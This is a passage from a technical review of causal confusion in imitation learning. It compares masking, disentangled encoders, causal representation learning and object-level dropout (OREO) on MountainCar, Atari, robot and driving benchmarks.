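If 2% of transitions contradict the cue, drawing each of them 49 times as often as the others makes them half of the training samples. If no transitions contradict it, reweighting can't help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize the same point for reinforcement learning in simulated levels. Their example is a mouse that learns to go to a corner because the cheese is usually there. A level gives no training signal against going to the corner if every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese.

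They also prove that a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most 1% of the levels, training can accept a policy that always goes to the corner. Their remedy is to train on levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. In a simulator, these can include new levels, but training on a fixed set of recordings can only use the exceptions already in it.

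Those exceptions can also be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues point out that noisy transitions may have a high loss that training cannot remove, so sampling by loss could waste effort on them. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) tested sampling rules on fixed recordings that included rare situations but no planted cue. In a grid world where 5% of the data came from a rare region, sampling by temporal-difference error gave 88.8% success in that region, barely above the 88.2% for uniform sampling. Favoring transitions with unusual positions raised success there to as much as 98.9%.

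That approach failed on a robot arm that sometimes had to push an object around an obstacle. In these cases no single measurement was unusual, only the relation between the object, the obstacle and the goal. The arm succeeded 49% of the time with uniform sampling, and between 38% and 51% of the time when Saxena and Scheinker scored transitions one at a time by how unusual they were. Its success rate rose to 69% when they scored stretches of 24 transitions by where the object was relative to its goal. The exceptions in the pedestrian example also depend on a relation, since neither a pedestrian nor an unlit brake light is unusual on its own.

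A few test runs can make harmful data easier to find. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually occurred against a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of runs. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs, each marked as a success or a failure, to estimate how much each demonstration had contributed to the outcomes. Removing the most harmful demonstrations and retraining raised success to 84%. A method that chose demonstrations from the recordings alone favored the more uniform horizontal pulls and barely improved the success rate.

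## What the variables in the graph are when the input is an image

In MountainCar, each entry in a mask refers to something meaningful, such as the car's speed. A game screen consists of pixels, and the same pixel may show the ball in one frame and background in the next. Hiding a fixed set of pixels could remove a scoreboard that stays in one place, but not a cue that moves. De Haan and colleagues therefore use an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called coordinates. The mask hides coordinates instead of pixels, so it can help only if the encoder puts the causes and the nuisance variables into different coordinates.

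### Why mixed coordinates defeat a mask

Suppose an encoder describes a driving scene with two coordinates, computed from a pedestrian variable and a light variable. The pedestrian variable is 1 if a pedestrian is in the road and 0 if the road is empty, and the light variable is 1 if the brake light is on and 0 if it is off. The first coordinate is the sum of the two variables, and the second is the pedestrian variable minus the light variable. This encoding loses no information, because half the sum of the coordinates is the pedestrian variable and half their difference is the light variable. The last three columns give the probability of braking for policies that clone the expert from different coordinates.

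| Pedestrian | Light | Sum | Difference | Sum visible | Difference visible | Both visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Present | Off | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent | On | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

No mask shows the pedestrian while hiding the light. A policy that receives only the sum can't distinguish a pedestrian with the light off from an empty road with the light on, and one that receives only the difference has to guess in 90% of recorded frames. A policy that receives both coordinates has access to the light as well as the pedestrian, as in ordinary cloning.

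A disentangled representation, in which each coordinate captures a separate factor of the scene, would solve this problem, but a mask can work without full disentanglement. The encoder may spread the pedestrian's position over five coordinates, or mix it with the pedestrian's speed, as long as none of those coordinates also carries information about the light.

De Haan and colleagues tested the requirement on confounded MountainCar. They applied a fixed random rotation to the list of position, speed and previous action, so each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of all three. They then trained the graph-parameterized policy and ran both kinds of search.

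| Search | Return, original coordinates | Return, rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

In MountainCar, the car loses one point per time step, so with rotated coordinates it took about 8 steps longer to reach the goal after the search by return, and 25 steps longer after the search by expert queries. Hiding a rotated coordinate removes a mixture of the original variables, and a random rotation will almost never make that mixture equal to the previous action alone. The longer times after both searches fit this explanation, but the paper gives no spreads and covers only one rotation, so the 8-step difference could be due to chance.

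### The β-VAE encoder

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. An encoder and a decoder train together. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. Training draws a random value for each coordinate from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from these values. The networks learn to minimize

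reconstruction error + β · Σᵢ KL( N(μᵢ, σᵢ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The penalty for one coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if the coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, but such a coordinate carries no information. A coordinate with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3 nats, which is then multiplied by β. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger β penalizes information more heavily. The hope is that describing a scene incurs the smallest penalty when each factor has its own coordinate.

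They trained the encoder on frames from both the expert's play and random play, so that it would also cover states the expert never reached. Judging by eye, they chose the smallest number of coordinates that still gave good reconstructions (30 or 50, depending on the game). They then kept the encoder fixed while training the policy, which took the means μ as its inputs.

A fixed encoder can discard information the policy needs, because it is trained to reconstruct pixels accurately whether or not they matter for the task. In an 84 by 84 frame of Pong, the ball covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, but the policy can't return a ball that is missing from its input. De Haan and colleagues report that using the fixed encoder lowers performance somewhat, even without the planted cue.

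The best evidence that the encoder separated the important factors is the resampling check on Pong described earlier. Randomizing the rejected coordinates did not change the ball or paddles, so those coordinates did not determine where the ball was. Some of the planted digits became unreadable, which suggests that the encoder had spread the digit over several coordinates, since setting each one randomly and independently would often not produce a real digit. This spread is harmless because a mask can hide all of those coordinates.

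### Why images alone cannot guarantee separation

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no training objective always separates the factors if the learner has only images and makes no further assumptions. Their theorem states that two or more independent factors can be re-encoded in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every original factor, while the new coordinates have the same joint distribution as the originals.

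For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, then so are the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A renderer that draws scenes from z₁ and z₂ has an equivalent that draws the same scenes from the mixtures. Both produce the same images equally often, so no amount of image data is enough to tell which pair is the real one.

The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because real scenes have structure and an encoder can separate the factors if its built-in biases happen to match that structure. To find out how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed.

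They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. A method and penalty strength chosen using labels on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on a different data set only 59.3% of the time. With the graph search, someone could instead train several encoders and keep the one that leads to the highest return, but each encoder would need its own policy network and search episodes.

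They also found that, for the β-VAE and most of the other methods, a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn coordinates less correlated with each other but the means more correlated, which is directly relevant to using the means as inputs.

The factors in expert recordings are not independent, which adds another difficulty. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian and the light have a correlation of 0.8, while their sum and difference are uncorrelated. An encoder that favors uncorrelated coordinates would therefore favor the sum and difference, which mix the two factors and so can't be used with a mask. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) makes the general point that independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for variables to be causal.

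The frames from random play probably helped de Haan and colleagues by weakening the correlations between variables. For example, if half the driving frames came from a car that braked at random, the correlation between the pedestrian and the light would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Finding the variables by intervening

Interventions can supply some of the information that images lack. If someone changes only how often pedestrians appear, the coordinates whose behavior changes must be related to pedestrians. The graph search uses interventions differently, since it takes the coordinates as given and only tests masks over them.

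Causal representation learning studies this problem, and its guarantees usually require many interventions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarizes a result showing that, when images are a linear mixture of the underlying variables, one perfect intervention per variable is sufficient to identify them all and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. A scene with 30 variables could therefore need 30 separate sets of recordings, each with a different variable under outside control.

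Since a mask only needs to separate groups of variables, a weaker guarantee could be enough. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni et al., 2026) proves one for the active block, the group of variables that the interventions affect. Each intervention may change several variables at once, and nobody has to know which. A suitable encoder can recover the block without mixing in other variables, although it may mix the variables inside the block. The proof requires the block to include the direct causes of all its variables. The interventions must also differ enough to cover every direction of variation within the block, which takes at least as many interventions as the block has variables.

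The method trains one classifier per intervention to tell the affected images from other images. The classifier's gradient shows which directions in the image features the intervention changed. A second network then learns coordinates for the images, with a penalty when these changes appear outside a designated set of coordinates.

Acartürk and colleagues tried this on videos of a simulated robot arm, where several of the theorem's assumptions didn't hold. With 32 coordinates in total, the designated ones predicted 23% of the variation in the true joint angles without the penalty and 61% with it. All 32 together predicted 67% with the penalty, so the designated coordinates held most of the joint-angle information that could be recovered. But only the arm's joints varied in these images, so the test doesn't show whether the method would keep a cue such as the brake light out of the designated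 coordinates.

Results on real images are less encouraging. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a tunnel with a colored light source, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. They controlled three color levels and two filter angles, and tested whether published methods could recover these five inputs from the camera images and other sensor readings. None of the three methods they tried did so consistently. The one that learns from interventions received 60,000 images, and its coordinates had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true inputs, compared with 0.891 on simulated images of the same tunnel.

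Gamella and colleagues attribute this method's failure to noise in the real images, since the simulator had none. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five inputs, so the images did contain the necessary information. Camera noise would matter for a robot but not for an Atari game, where the same game state always produces the same screen.

*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) learns causal graphs from pictures of dominoes and other simple machines, but its encoder trains on labels that give the numerical value of every variable in every picture, which makes the problem much easier. In a controlled domino task, adding 1,800 records from interventions was enough to recover the true graph, while adding the same number of observations left the direction of six arrows undetermined. In imitation learning, the direction of the arrows is already known,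 since they can only run from the features to the action. But a policy trained on images lacks the list of variables, which Ding and colleagues assume from the start.

A learner can find the right variables and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs an example in which a learner recovers the hidden variables, apart from their order and scale, but its causal model is wrong even about the interventions it learned from.

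### A second attempt on Atari

De Haan and colleagues had released code only for MountainCar, so Park and colleagues re-implemented the whole image method to compare it with their own. They trained a β-VAE, froze it, and trained a policy on its coordinates. The policy predicted the expert's actions no better than chance.

The encoder probably caused this result by dropping details that the policy needed, as Park and colleagues also suspect. Mixed coordinates would not explain it, because a rotation mixes coordinates without destroying information, and a policy that received all of them could still fit the demonstrations. Park and colleagues solved the problem by training the encoder to predict the expert's action as well as to rebuild the image.

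An action-prediction loss brings back the missing information, but it could also leave causes and nuisance variables mixed together. The loss rewards any coordinate that helps to predict the action, including one that combines the pedestrian with the brake light, so it doesn't train the encoder to keep them apart.

The table compares ordinary cloning from pixels with the re-implemented method before any search. The scores are averages over eight training runs, and the last two rows cover all 27 games.

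| | Cloning, cue shown | β-VAE and masks, cue shown | Cloning, ordinary screen | β-VAE and masks, ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.2 | −2.7 | 3.7 | −19.8 |
| Enduro | 241 | 143 | 226 | 183 |
| UpNDown | 4,221 | 2,631 | 3,782 | 3,062 |
| Median, human-normalized | 44.1% | 36.2% | 46.7% | 36.8% |
| Mean, human-normalized | 73.2% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 85.4% |

The β-VAE method scored below plain cloning on 22 of the 27 games when the cue was shown. The means are close because the β-VAE method did much better on a few of the other games, such as Boxing, where it scored 34.8 and plain cloning scored 18.8.

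Something other than causal confusion seems to have hurt the β-VAE policy in Pong. It lost almost every point on the ordinary screen, which had no planted cue to mislead it. Its score was 17 points higher when the screen also showed the previous action. The encoder may have represented the ball so poorly that even a misleading cue helped.

Park and colleagues also ran the search by return for 100 episodes on six games. Scores rose slightly but were still lower than those of their own method on most of the games. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning disentangled representations from images.

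These results look much less favorable to the search than the original ones, in which it clearly beat cloning with the cue on all three games. The two sets of experiments don't directly contradict each other, though, because their baselines differ. On Atari, de Haan and colleagues compared the search with cloning on the same β-VAE coordinates, whereas Park and colleagues compared it with cloning from pixels. A search could undo all the harm the cue does to a β-VAE policy and still leave that policy worse than a network that learns its own features.

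There is separate evidence that fixing the encoder lowers performance. Park and colleagues trained another kind of autoencoder on eight of the confounded games, and cloning from its fixed features reached a mean of 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for cloning from pixels.

The set-ups also differed in the length of the searches, which were 10 to 20 times as long in the original work. If returns are equally noisy, ten times as many episodes make the standard error of each feature's weight about a third as large. The original policies saw pairs of frames, which reveal the ball's direction, while the later ones saw single frames. The experts were also trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. The later work shows that the original Atari results depend on an encoder that another group could not easily reproduce, but given these differences, it does not refute them.

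### Masks over ordinary network features

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, do not use a disentangled representation. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies the mask to the output of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The network divides the camera image into a grid of 15 by 20 cells and computes 512 numbers for each cell, which gives the 153,600 mask entries mentioned earlier. The method trains the encoder and the policy together, which avoids the problem of an encoder that leaves out the ball. The policy also receives the joint positions of the robot's arms. The mask never covers these, although they partly reveal what the robot has just done.

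To justify masking such features, they offer a proposition about structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. The proposition is that the model of an imitation policy is "uniquely solvable" with respect to the action, meaning that the action can take exactly one value once its direct causes and the noise are fixed. The proof uses a known result that this holds for any single variable with no arrow to itself. The action has no such arrow because it depends only on the current observation.

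The proposition is correct, but it doesn't show that a mask can remove a nuisance variable from mixed coordinates. Suppose an encoder outputs the sum and the difference of the pedestrian and light variables. The expert's action is a well-defined function of these coordinates, because half their total is the pedestrian variable. The action depends on both coordinates, so the correct graph has an arrow from each to the action. A learner that finds this graph will keep both, and the policy will still receive information about the light. Rotated MountainCar also meets the proposition's condition, yet the search did worse there.

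Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "disentangled". Chen and colleagues take it to mean that any two features are independent once the previous action is known. They are right that the graph search doesn't need this, since it worked on MountainCar, where the car's position and speed are related. But the search does need every coordinate to avoid combining a cause with a nuisance variable, and the proposition doesn't address that.

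The evidence for Causal-ACT therefore rests on the cube-passing experiment described earlier, in which six irrelevant cubes were on the table only during training. The experiment also included an ordinary ACT policy trained with domain randomization, meaning that the number, colors and positions of the irrelevant cubes varied across the demonstrations.

| Policy | Lifted the cube | Completed the transfer | Transfers per lift |
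|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACT | 54% | 23% | 43% |
| Masked training, random mask | 82% | 48% | 59% |
| Masked training, mask from the search | 84% | 82% | 98% |
| Masked training, all features visible | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Domain randomization, always six cubes | 59% | 34% | 58% |
| Domain randomization, one to six cubes | 98% | 91% | 93% |

The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's success rate as 88%, but that is the share of episodes in which the robot touched the cube. The share with completed transfers is 82% in both of the paper's tables.

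Domain randomization did best when each number of cubes from one to six was equally common, since the training scenes then came closest to the empty table in the test. Varying only the colors and positions of six cubes helped much less. Domain randomization needed new demonstrations with the varied cubes, while Causal-ACT used the original ones.

Masked training with a random mask raised completed transfers from 23% to 48%, and the search raised them to 82%. By this count, masked training accounts for 25 of the 59 percentage points gained and the search for 34. Almost all of the search's contribution came after the robot had picked up the cube, since the robot lifted it 82% of the time with a random mask and 84% with the search. If the search helped mainly by stopping the irrelevant cubes from distracting the robot, we would expect it to help with finding and grasping the red cube as well.

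Each result is an average over three training runs, so the random-mask figure may come from as few as three masks. We can't tell whether 48% is typical without knowing how much results vary between masks. Testing a few dozen random masks would tell us, and would also show whether the search does better than keeping the best mask it has tried.

A search with only 50 returns can help even though it can't identify the features. Suppose, as an idealized case, that each return is the sum of 153,600 effects of equal size, one for each visible feature, and that chance doesn't affect it. The search tries 50 random masks, then keeps the features that appeared more often in the better ones. By my calculation, it would make the right choice for only about 50.7% of the features. Yet the resulting mask would score more than five standard deviations above the average random mask, because the slight advantage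 adds up over so many features.

The conditions during the search also matter. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the irrelevant cubes were on the table during the 50 search episodes. If they were, policies that relied on the cubes would have had the same returns as policies that ignored them, so the returns would not have favored hiding the cubes. If they were not, the search had 50 trial runs under the test conditions, while ordinary ACT had none.

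The irrelevant cubes had the same colors and positions in every demonstration, so they could not correlate with the expert's actions unless an arm covered or moved one. By the definition used so far, they are not nuisance variables. Ordinary ACT may have failed in the test simply because an empty table was unfamiliar. Adding a cue that tracks the robot's previous action would test more directly whether masks over ordinary features can correct causal confusion.

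Such a cue might be hard to remove. The encoder trains together with the policy under random masks, so it learns to keep useful information available when half of its features are missing. The obvious way to do that is to store the information in many features. A cue that predicts the expert's action is useful during training, so the encoder would probably store it in many features too, and a mask would have to hide all of them.

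## Dropping objects at random during training

Feature dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero while the policy trains, so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. When the policy acts, it receives the whole input. The method needs only the original demonstrations and, unlike most of the methods so far, doesn't try to find out which features the expert responds to.

### Hiding the car's past

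Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, used this idea in a driving policy for Waymo, a self-driving car company. The policy trained on 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth. It received overhead pictures instead of camera images. These showed the road, the traffic lights, the planned route and other road users. One picture showed the car's own past positions as a trail of dots.

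A network can fit the recordings by extrapolating this trail. An expert slows down before a stop sign, so in the recordings the dots in the trail get closer together before every stop. The network may learn to stop only when this pattern appears. When the network drives, the dots show its own past motion. It has not slowed down, so the dots stay evenly spaced and it drives past the sign.

Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. In those examples the network had to predict the expert's path from the rest of the scene.

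The finished policy drove a real car. But it had also trained on artificially disturbed paths and with extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so we can't tell from its success how much erasing the trail contributed. The designers also had to know which input was likely to mislead the policy.

### The graph search with nothing masked

De Haan and colleagues used feature dropout as a baseline for their graph search. They trained the graph-parameterized policy as usual, then skipped the search and ran the policy with the all-ones mask, which keeps every feature. On MountainCar and Hopper, dropout did better than ordinary cloning with the previous action visible, but significantly worse than searching by return. It also did worse than searching with expert queries on both tasks. On Atari, dropout improved on cloning only in UpNDown.

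De Haan and colleagues cite *ChauffeurNet* as the source of this baseline, but in that paper Bansal and colleagues hid only one input, which they had chosen, and left half of their training examples complete. De Haan and colleagues hid each feature half of the time, including the causes, so on the Atari games their network almost never trained on a complete input. The weak results there may be better evidence about this version of dropout than about hiding a single suspicious input.

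There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from the all-ones mask. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's result implies that when everything is visible, a perfectly trained network that receives the mask would make the same predictions as ordinary cloning with unlimited data. The network in *ChauffeurNet* can also tell when the trail is missing, because it sees a single dot instead. In principle, it could look for stop signs when there is no trail and still follow the trail when there is one.

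Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real training. One network has to handle all the masks with limited data, and it will probably reuse what it learned from incomplete inputs when the input is complete.

### What dropping does to a simple policy

A small calculation shows what this reuse can do. Let the pedestrian variable be +1 if a pedestrian is in the road and −1 if not, and let the light variable be +1 if the brake light is on and −1 if it is off. A simple policy computes

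a × pedestrian + b × light

and brakes if the result is positive. Training adjusts a and b to minimize the squared difference between this result and the expert's action, which is +1 for braking and −1 for not braking. A hidden variable counts as zero.

Suppose the recording is so short that the pedestrian and the light always agree. Ordinary cloning fits it perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1, including a = 0 and b = 1, which follows the light. If training hides each variable half the time, the best weights are a = b = ⅔. When a pedestrian is present and the light is off, the result is zero, so the policy has no preference, which is better than following the light but doesn't make the car stop.

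In a longer recording, the two variables disagree in 10% of frames. Ordinary cloning then correctly learns a = 1 and b = 0. With random dropping, the best weights are a = 0.81 and b = 0.48. The policy still brakes for a pedestrian when the light is off, since 0.81 − 0.48 is positive. But it now also relies on the light, because the light is the best available predictor whenever the pedestrian is hidden.

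Dropping objects at random thus spreads a policy's reliance over everything that predicts the expert's action. This helps if a policy cloned without dropping would have relied on the nuisance variable, but can do harm if it would have relied on the cause.

### From single units to blocks to objects

Dropping features independently works poorly on images because neighboring features carry much of the same information. A convolutional network divides an image into a grid of cells and describes each cell with a list of numbers, called units. Suppose the policy can read the digit printed on the screen from any one of nine units. If training drops each unit half of the time, all nine disappear in only about one of every 512 images, and the policy can still read the digit in the rest.

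Block dropout, or DropBlock, removes square groups of neighboring cells. A block can cover a whole digit, but its position is random, so it may instead cut an object in half or cover parts of two objects. It also can't remove several copies of an object from different places at once.

Park and colleagues developed OREO, short for "object-aware regularization", to drop whole objects. It groups cells that look alike and drops all the cells in a group together, without needing object labels.

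### How OREO works

To form the groups, OREO uses a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. Its encoder turns an 84 by 84 image into a grid of about 10 by 10 vectors. The VQ-VAE replaces each vector with the nearest prototype from a learned codebook of 512, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from these prototypes. Each grid cell's code is the number of its prototype in the codebook.

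For an image s, let h be the encoder's vectors, e the nearest prototypes and d(e) the rebuilt image. Training minimizes

‖s − d(e)‖² + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + 0.25 ‖sg[e] − h‖²

Here sg[·] means training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the rebuilt image accurate. The second moves the prototypes toward the encoder's vectors, and the third keeps those vectors close to their prototypes.

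Training the policy then works as follows:

1. Compute the code of every cell in every demonstration image.
2. Take an image and flip a coin for each of the 512 codes. Each code has a probability p of being dropped, with p = 0.5 by default.
3. Compute the policy's own features for the image, and set them to zero in every cell whose code was dropped.
4. Multiply the remaining features by 1/(1 − p).
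5. Train the policy to predict the expert's action from the result.

The policy has its own encoder, which starts as a copy of the VQ-VAE's and continues to train. The original VQ-VAE only determines which cells belong together. Training a separate encoder avoids much of the harm a fixed encoder causes when it leaves out details the policy needs. Park and colleagues drew five masks for each image, which they found slightly better than one.

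In this example, a grid has nine cells with one feature each. The coin flips keep the codes for the background, ball and paddle but drop the code for the digit that shows the previous action. The table gives each cell's content and its feature before and after the code is dropped.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Background: 1 → 2 | Background: 1 → 2 | Paddle: 3 → 6 |
| Middle | Background: 1 → 2 | Ball: 5 → 10 | Paddle: 3 → 6 |
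| Bottom | Digit: 4 → 0 | Digit: 2 → 0 | Background: 1 → 2 |

With p = 0.5, the remaining features are doubled. Each feature is therefore doubled half of the time and zero the other half, so its average equals its original value. This gives the features the same average scale during training as when the policy acts with nothing hidden. The formula de Haan and colleagues used for their baseline does not rescale the remaining features.

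Flipping a separate coin for each cell would hide both parts of the digit a quarter of the time. OREO hides both half of the time, and would still do so if the digit covered nine cells. This rate depends on the digit's cells sharing one code. If they had three different codes, OREO would hide the whole digit only an eighth of the time.

Park and colleagues found that parts of the same object, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to have "the same or similar" codes. Similar codes still get separate coin flips, so the size of the codebook matters. They compared codebooks of 64, 128 and 512 codes on eight games and found that a codebook could be too small or too large. The ball and the background may share a code if the codebook is too small, and an object may be split across several codes if it is too large.

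### Results on 27 Atari games

Park and colleagues trained policies on single frames from 20 or 50 recorded runs per game. The expert was a reinforcement learning program near the end of its training. Park and colleagues compared OREO with dropout of single units, block dropout and two common image alterations, cutout and random shift. Cutout covers a random square of the image, and random shift moves the whole image by up to four pixels. The table gives human-normalized scores over 27 games, based on eight training runs per game.

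| Method | Mean, cue shown | Median, cue shown | Mean, ordinary screen | Median, ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% | 82.0% | 46.7% |
| Single-unit dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 91.5% | 53.3% |
| Block dropout | 91.7% | 49.8% | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 42.0% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Random shift | 88.1% | 47.6% | 91.7% | 47.3% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% | 114.9% | 53.6% |

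With the previous action on the screen, OREO had the best score on 15 games. It beat ordinary cloning on every game except Asterix and Breakout. It scored 14.2 on Pong, compared with 3.2 for cloning, and 523 on Enduro, compared with 241. On UpNDown, the gain over cloning was proportionally smaller, from 4,221 to 4,578, and block dropout did better with 4,789.

OREO's lead over block dropout is 13.9 percentage points in the mean but only 1.4 in the median. A few games with large gains probably account for much of the difference in means. OREO scored 36.4 on Boxing, for example, almost twice cloning's 18.8.

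Dropping objects may also not explain all of OREO's lead. Unlike the other dropout methods, OREO starts its encoder with weights from the VQ-VAE. Park and colleagues tested dropout on VQ-VAE features, but with the encoder fixed. On eight games, single-unit dropout averaged 45.7% and block dropout 53.0%, compared with 100.1% for OREO. Those results show that the encoder needs to keep training. A fairer test of dropping objects would give block dropout the same starting weights and let its encoder train too.

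On the ordinary screens, OREO had the best score on 14 games but averaged 0.0 on DemonAttack in all eight runs, compared with 238.8 for cloning and 359.3 for single-unit dropout. With the previous action printed on the screen, OREO scored 224.5 on the same game and beat cloning's 157.2. Park and colleagues do not explain the failure. Since the two versions differ only in a small digit, dropping objects seems unlikely to be inherently unsuitable for this game.

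### Does OREO correct causal confusion?

OREO's mean score is 32.4 percentage points higher than ordinary cloning's when the screen shows the previous action as a digit, and 32.9 points higher when it doesn't. Adding the digit lowers OREO's score by 9.3 points and cloning's by 8.8. If OREO mainly stopped policies from relying on the digit, we would expect the digit to lower its score less than cloning's.

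Park and colleagues interpret the gain on ordinary screens as evidence that OREO also corrects naturally occurring causal confusion. Their Pong result supports this. The scoreboard in Pong misleads ordinary cloning, and OREO raised the score from 3.7 to 12.5 without anyone pointing out the scoreboard.

The other explanation is that OREO is a good general defense against overfitting. Random shift hides no objects, but with the cue on the screen it still raised the mean from 73.2% to 88.1%, almost half of OREO's gain. It didn't help on Pong, where its score was −0.1, so both explanations may be right for different games.

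Park and colleagues also compared where the networks were most active on images from Enduro. OREO's encoder responded to approaching cars, while the cloned policy's encoder responded mainly to a small area around its own car and to the scoreboard. This shows that OREO's policy had learned to use more of the scene, but it may still have been using the cue. Changing the printed digit during play and watching for a change in the policy's actions would test this directly. Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Pong scoreboard, but report it only for ordinary cloning.

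### Demonstrations, drop rates and several frames

In further tests on eight of the confounded games, OREO beat ordinary cloning with 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 demonstrations. It also beat single-unit and block dropout except with five demonstrations, which Park and colleagues suggest were too few to train the VQ-VAE reliably. Block dropout consistently beat single-unit dropout, which fits the argument that neighboring units carry the same information.

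Scores rose as the probability of dropping a code increased from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75. At 0.75, the policy receives an average of a quarter of the codes in each training image. The main results use the default of 0.5, so more tuning might have improved them.

In another test, the policy received four consecutive frames instead of one. OREO dropped the same codes from all four.

| Method | Mean, one frame | Mean, four frames |
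|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 70.8% | 62.3% |
| OREO | 100.1% | 87.4% |

The extra frames made both OREO and cloning worse, though OREO remained clearly better. Memory had a similar effect on driving policies. OREO doesn't prevent this decline, likely in part because it hides an object in all the frames or in none. Whenever the paddle is visible, so is its movement, which reveals the player's recent actions.

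### Comparison with methods that practice

OREO needs no interaction with the game, so Park and colleagues compared it with two methods that do, GAIL and DRIL. DRIL (disagreement-regularized imitation learning) trains several cloned policies, then uses reinforcement learning to keep the final policy away from states where the clones disagree.

GAIL and DRIL each trained for 20 million steps of play on each of six confounded games, which is almost four days of continuous play at normal speed even at one frame per step. OREO scored higher on most of the games, and GAIL scored close to zero on most. Park and colleagues accept that GAIL and DRIL might overtake OREO with more training. They also found that combining OREO with DRIL on CrazyClimber and Pong let DRIL learn from fewer steps.

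OREO takes longer to train than ordinary cloning because it has to train the VQ-VAE as well. On 50,000 examples, training took six hours on one graphics processor, compared with three for ordinary cloning. Running the policy doesn't require the VQ-VAE.

### Driving in a simulator

Park and colleagues also tested OREO in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained policies on 150 demonstrations recorded in daytime weather, without adding a misleading cue. Each of the four tasks had 25 routes. The table gives success rates averaged over four training runs.

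| Task | Ordinary cloning | Single-unit dropout | Block dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% ± 1.7 | 82.0% ± 8.3 | 74.0% ± 3.5 | 87.0% ± 4.4 |
| One turn | 43.0% ± 9.1 | 59.0% ± 3.3 | 53.0% ± 5.2 | 70.0% ± 7.2 |
| Navigation | 16.9% ± 7.6 | 30.4% ± 10.7 | 21.7% ± 9.2 | 35.7% ± 10.2 |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% ± 4.5 | 26.0% ± 6.0 | 19.0% ± 5.2 | 30.0% ± 4.5 |

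OREO had the highest average on all four tasks. It beat ordinary cloning by a large margin, but on the two navigation tasks its lead over single-unit dropout was smaller than the spread between runs. OREO still failed on about two-thirds of the navigation routes.

Single-unit dropout did better than block dropout on every task, the opposite of the result on Atari. This is evidence against a general rule that dropping larger pieces works better. The best size to drop probably depends on the images, since a block that covers a digit in an Atari game may cover something different in a view of a road.

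### A retest on human play

All the Atari results above come from recordings of a program playing the games. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 15 games for a total of 1,160 minutes. They compared their method, which uses the players' gaze, with baselines that included OREO. They trained eight policies per game and tested each 100 times.

On ordinary screens, OREO improved on cloning by an average of 13.0% per game, with a median of 9.9%. On confounded screens, which show the previous action, the average was 11.3% and the median 7.0%. OREO did worse than cloning on three games with ordinary screens (Breakout, Seaquest and UpNDown) and four with confounded screens (Alien, Assault, Breakout and Seaquest).

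These percentages are not human-normalized scores, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. But 14 games appear in both sets of experiments, and each game's percentage gain can be calculated from the published scores. With the previous action shown, the average gain over these games is about 22% in Park and colleagues' experiments and about 11% in the retest. Enduro accounts for much of the difference, with a gain of 117% in the original experiments and 6% in the retest.

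The retest differed in several ways. People may play less consistently than a trained program. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tuned each method's settings, including the number of frames the policy received, and a better-tuned baseline leaves less room for improvement.

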